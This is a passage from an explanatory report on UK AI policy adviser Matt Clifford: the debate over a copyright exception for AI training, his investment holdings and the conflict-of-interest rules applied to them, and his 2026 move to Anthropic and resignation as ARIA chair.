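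The picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, gives his argument some support. Getty accused the company of copying its pictures for training, but dropped that claim after accepting there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. A strict British rule can therefore lead companies to train abroad without earning British artists anything.

Witnesses told a Lords committee that the licensing market was "in its early stages", and that many creators gained nothing from deals between AI companies and large picture libraries or publishers (UK Parliament). But slow progress on licensing is a weak argument for the copyright exception, because artists would have even less to bargain with if companies could use their work without a licence.

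#### The government's position

Most respondents to the consultation wanted AI companies to pay for training data, and very few wanted a new copyright exception, according to a December 2025 government progress statement discussed at a UK parliamentary hearing. Respondents to consultations aren't a representative sample, and the creative industries had organised well, but the results gave ministers little evidence of support for the proposal.

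The exception had still not become law by October 2026. Clifford had called the existing restrictions an obstacle to Britain's ambitions, but Narayan was by then describing them as a kind of safeguard. He said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission are more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution. Copyright law applies whether or not a model is dangerous, so it is a poor substitute for the safety law that Labour promised.

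### Whether the government listened to too few people

Gina Neff, who directs a centre on technology and democracy at Cambridge, told the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale in March 2025 that many people in civil society were frustrated by "the lack of access to tech policymaking in government". She wanted ministers to draw on a wider range of experts. Neff was criticising the government as a whole, but an unnamed industry source quoted in the same article, *Revealed*, criticised Clifford's role more bluntly, objecting that ministers had given "one man" with large AI investments the job of writing the policy. Kidron made a similar point about Clifford, telling the Guardian that a government that listens only to people who benefit from a policy will hear that it is a great idea.

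Clifford did consult others when preparing the Plan. *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition* (Air Street Press), from a firm that invests in AI, mentions a roundtable at 10 Downing Street and an invitation to submit written views. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data, also contributed in summer 2024. It welcomed the inclusion of some of its ideas in the Plan, but thought the proposals for the National Data Library needed more public oversight and more detail on how people affected by AI would be heard (ODI).

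Neff's criticism therefore seems fair, but the idea that one man wrote policy alone is exaggerated. An investor leading a six-week review was likely to hear more from people who build and fund AI than from people who live with its effects. Ministers' regular meetings with the Startup Coalition, an industry lobby group, added to the impression that industry was heard more. Copyright is the weakest example of policy made by a closed group. Anyone could respond to the consultation, and nearly two years after Kidron called it "fixed", AI companies still do not have the exception she opposed.

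## Clifford's investments and the rules meant to manage them

Clifford kept most of his investments while he was adviser, including shares in companies that could gain from the policies he was promoting. DSIT responded by publishing a list of his interests and setting conditions on what he could do with them.

The last version of *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, updated on 24 February 2025, lists 40 companies in which Clifford had invested directly. They include Entrepreneurs First, the German defence technology company Helsing, the San Francisco Compute Company and Faculty, an AI company whose shares he had just sold. He also held stakes in four other companies through a partnership, EF3 Holdings, and had money in six investment funds. The register doesn't give the value or percentage of any stake.

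The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published the register on 10 October 2024, five weeks after Clifford had finished his review for the Plan, so the public had no official list to check while he was carrying it out. On the same day, DSIT partly answered a Freedom of Information request about his and another investor's shares in Faculty (DSIT, *Response*, 2024). The request may well have prompted the register.

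### The 449 companies missing from the register

In March 2025 the newsletter Democracy for Sale used the same law to obtain a much longer list. It showed that Entrepreneurs First held stakes in 449 technology companies, many in health technology and life sciences. The register had named the firm but not the companies it had invested in.

Clifford owned the 40 direct holdings himself. Entrepreneurs First owned the 449 stakes, so he would gain from those companies' success only through his share of the firm. On LinkedIn he said the companies built at Entrepreneurs First were worth more than $11 billion combined, a figure that covers the whole value of the companies and not just the firm's stakes in them.

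The omission still mattered, because Entrepreneurs First was his main business. DSIT apparently kept the portfolio off the register because it considered the information commercially sensitive. It released the list within about two months of refusing to, so the objection can't have been very strong.

### The conditions of appointment

Clifford agreed to 15 conditions when he became adviser. The strictest concerned companies that did all or much of their business in "the Scope", the conditions' term for AI applications, training AI models, AI safety tools, digital skills in the UK, and computing or digital infrastructure.

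| Subject | What Clifford agreed to | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies within the Scope | To make no new investments, and to change existing holdings only with the Permanent Secretary's written consent | While adviser |
| Public procurement | To take no part in any decision | While adviser |
| Matters in which he had a financial interest | To withdraw from discussions and decisions | While adviser |
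| Entrepreneurs First | To take no part in investment decisions and give no investment advice | While adviser and for ten weeks afterwards |
| Faculty | To sell his shares for no more than their price when he signed the agreement | As soon as reasonably possible, with a review after six months |

Entrepreneurs First also could not invest in companies within the Scope that Clifford had advised or coached since his appointment. This stopped him from helping a start-up as adviser and then having his firm invest in it. He could therefore take no part in choosing investments at Entrepreneurs First, which he still led.

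Faculty was the only company whose shares he had to sell. The price cap prevented him from profiting if his appointment made the company more valuable. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* recorded the sale on 24 February 2025, six weeks after he started. DSIT did not publish the price or name the buyer.

#### Shares in a computing company

For most other holdings, the conditions amounted to a freeze. One example is the San Francisco Compute Company, which deals in computing power, something the Plan wanted Britain to have much more of.

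The value of Clifford's stake isn't public, but suppose it was worth £10,000 on the day before his appointment and £15,000 by June 2025. He could not have bought more shares. To sell, he would have needed the consent of the Permanent Secretary, who could have limited him to £10,000. But the limit covered only sales he asked to make during the appointment, so he could have kept the shares until he left and sold them in August for the full £15,000. When he left, he only had to discuss with the Permanent Secretary whether he held confidential information and how it might affect his future investments.

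It is harder to say whether he could advise on data centres while he owned the shares. He would clearly have had to leave any discussion about a department hiring the company. A general policy such as faster grid connections might also have affected the company's value, but only slightly and perhaps in either direction, since more data centres could bring it business or lower the price of computing. If the rule had covered such a remote interest, he would have had to withdraw from much of his job. He attended the AI Energy Council's discussions of power for data centres, so DSIT evidently didn't read the rule that broadly.

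The conditions were fairly good at stopping Clifford from trading on what he learned or steering a contract towards a company he part-owned. They did little about the broader worry that an investor in AI companies would favour policies that suited the industry. Ministers could have removed that worry only by making him sell far more of his investments or by choosing someone else.

#### The ten weeks after he left

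If Clifford's last day as adviser was 31 July 2025, the ten weeks ended on 9 October, and he could rejoin Entrepreneurs First's investment decisions the next day. The Permanent Secretary could have released him sooner by confirming in writing that he had no commercially valuable knowledge of government policy in the relevant field. DSIT does not appear to have published any such confirmation.

The ten-week period was short compared with the time needed to carry out the policies he had worked on. When it ended, for example, UKAEA was still at an early stage in its search for a partner at Culham. His knowledge of the government's plans could have remained useful to an investor for much longer, although the duty of confidentiality in his appointment was not limited to ten weeks.

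### Hakluyt, Accurx and the Startup Coalition

Journalists began asking about gaps in the register within days of the appointment. In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* revealed that the register omitted Clifford's seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI. The fund is an offshoot of Hakluyt, an advisory firm with close links to Labour. Varun Chandra, who created the fund, had become Starmer's business adviser and reportedly kept an interest in it.

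Clifford had joined the board in June 2024, a month before he started work on the Plan. DSIT told the newsletter that he had left, but the fund's website still listed him. The fund then said he had stepped down the previous week, when the newsletter had started asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company. DSIT said he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full".

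Democracy for Sale understood that Clifford had told DSIT about the Hakluyt role and the interests he held through Entrepreneurs First. If so, he had declared them and the department did not publish them. The code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which DSIT applied to him, requires people to declare publicly any interest that might conflict with their duties, or might appear to. A seat on the board of an AI fund met that test for someone writing the government's AI plan. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics, called the omission a "failure of government". That description is fairer than the article's headline, which blames Clifford.

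Clifford had a financial interest in Accurx, which sells messaging and appointment-booking software to the National Health Service (NHS) and had earned at least £27 million from it in four years. Entrepreneurs First held about 12% of the company on behalf of Clifford and a group of other investors. The register listed his unpaid directorship of Accurx but not this stake. Clifford said he had never been involved in any health or NHS policy that touched on Accurx's work. From January 2025, the conditions of his adviser's post also barred him from NHS purchasing decisions, but the published conditions do not cover his earlier work on the Plan.

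The third dispute was about lobbying. Entrepreneurs First had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the Startup Coalition, and its chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the coalition's board. The coalition, which also received money from Google, lobbied for the copyright exception that many artists opposed. Democracy for Sale found that ministers had met the coalition about once a month on average to discuss AI regulation and copyright. A spokesperson said it should be "no shock" that a group representing start-ups talks to ministers regularly.

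Clifford's firm therefore had links to a group lobbying for a change he had recommended. This doesn't show that he directed the lobbying or that the coalition wrote his recommendation. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he later told MPs that he had "no part in the drafting" of the government's position on copyright because he became adviser after the consultation had opened. That is true of the consultation, but he had finished the review behind the Plan months earlier.

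Nobody has produced evidence in any of the three cases that Clifford changed his advice to benefit an investment, or that his interests changed ministers' decisions. But George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption told Democracy for Sale that withholding hundreds of interests raised "serious questions" about whether DSIT was managing conflicts properly.

### No published record of recusals

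DSIT could have answered Havenhand by showing when Clifford had withdrawn from discussions, but it does not appear to have published any record of this. The register lists his interests and the conditions, but no recusals. He may have recused himself often, or the need may rarely have arisen.

ARIA published even less about his investments. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) lists his directorships, including those at Entrepreneurs First and Accurx, but says members' personal shareholdings "have been disclosed but not published". Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, so journalists could not use it to get a fuller list from the agency.

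DSIT had nevertheless become more open since 2023, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI. At the time, DSIT's Permanent Secretary wrote to a Lords committee summarising the measures for managing Hogarth's interests, but refused to publish the agreed statement because it was commercially sensitive, according to correspondence published by UK Parliament. Clifford's conditions were public, although nobody outside government could check how well they worked.

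### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, as managing director of international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, as part of a 70-person policy and global affairs team. He wrote that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

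He had left the adviser's post 13 months earlier, and his published conditions did not stop him from working for an AI company. The immediate difficulty was that he still chaired ARIA and planned to continue. ARIA funds a good deal of research involving AI. It also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted, citing the technology news site Sifted. Clifford would therefore be chairing a public body while working for one of its suppliers.

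#### How Anthropic and ARIA defended the arrangement

Anthropic said Clifford would recuse himself from anything at ARIA that involved the company. It added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made decisions on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). The company also said Clifford had no sight of ARIA's commercial discussions with it, which the executives had handled with outside lawyers. An ARIA spokesperson said the business department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations".

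The point about executives was consistent with what Clifford had told MPs a year earlier, that ARIA's board did not get involved in individual programmes or projects. But ARIA's rules on staff leaving had looked incomplete at the same hearing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what would stop programme directors, who choose the research ARIA funds, from joining organisations they had funded. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, replied that a policy was still in development.

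#### Chi Onwurah's objection

Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said that Clifford's plan to stay at ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would prevent commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

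Her question about information was the hardest for the government to answer, because someone who is recused from a decision still knows what they have learned about other companies. Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, gave an example in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026). As chair, Clifford could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and Darling counted at least four start-ups that Anthropic had bought in 2026. Darling did not say that Clifford had passed anything on, and The Next Web reported that nobody had accused Clifford of acting improperly.

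#### The resignation

Clifford announced on 7 September that he would step down from ARIA so that his new job did not become "a distraction" from its work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that he agreed to stay until 6 November at the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be right, since the pressure could have led him to resign without anyone asking him to.

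Clifford said he had completed his first full term as chair in August. Officials knew about the Anthropic job by then. Unless the government had already committed to a second term, it could have avoided the dispute by appointing a new chair at that point.

#### The government's reply

Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September, the date she had requested. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with the Interim Permanent Secretary in August. Clifford was to recuse himself from decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to give the company an advantage.

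For the two months until Clifford left, the department agreed a further set of rules:

- Clifford should recuse himself from decisions on the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately, even indirectly.
- He should not use ARIA's information to help Anthropic, and should keep sensitive government information confidential.
- ARIA and Anthropic should agree no partnerships.
- He should not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
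- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and report any concerns.

ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these rules. As far as the published descriptions show, the government set stricter rules for a chair about to leave than for one it had expected to stay. That suggests the August safeguards were too weak, although McDonald did not say so. He said he had confidence in the current rules but asked officials to consider how the new department could manage conflicts better.

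McDonald clearly set out the dates and safeguards, but did not include the assessment itself or answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Liam Byrne, who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, had asked Reynolds to publish the assessment and the advice behind it. His letter for the committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), set a deadline of 11 September. No reply from Reynolds appears to be public.

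#### Whether a longer wait would have helped

Byrne also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior policy jobs to technology companies. Sunak, who first brought Clifford into government, had made such a move too, taking a role at Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Darling wanted a legally required cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies affected by it.

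Clifford had criticised similar delays in September 2025. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that notice periods and gardening leave, when employees are paid to stay away from work before they can join a rival, were among the biggest problems for British research. His examples were people who want to leave big AI companies to start new ones, and ARIA's finance chief, whose long notice period had delayed the agency's launch. He was not discussing people who leave government with knowledge of its plans.

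The effect of Darling's proposal would depend on how long the ban lasted and when it started. A one-year ban starting when Clifford left Number 10 would have expired a month before Anthropic announced his job, while a two-year ban would have barred him from the job until the end of July 2027. If the ban had started only when he left ARIA, even a short one would have prevented him from holding the ARIA and Anthropic positions at the same time.
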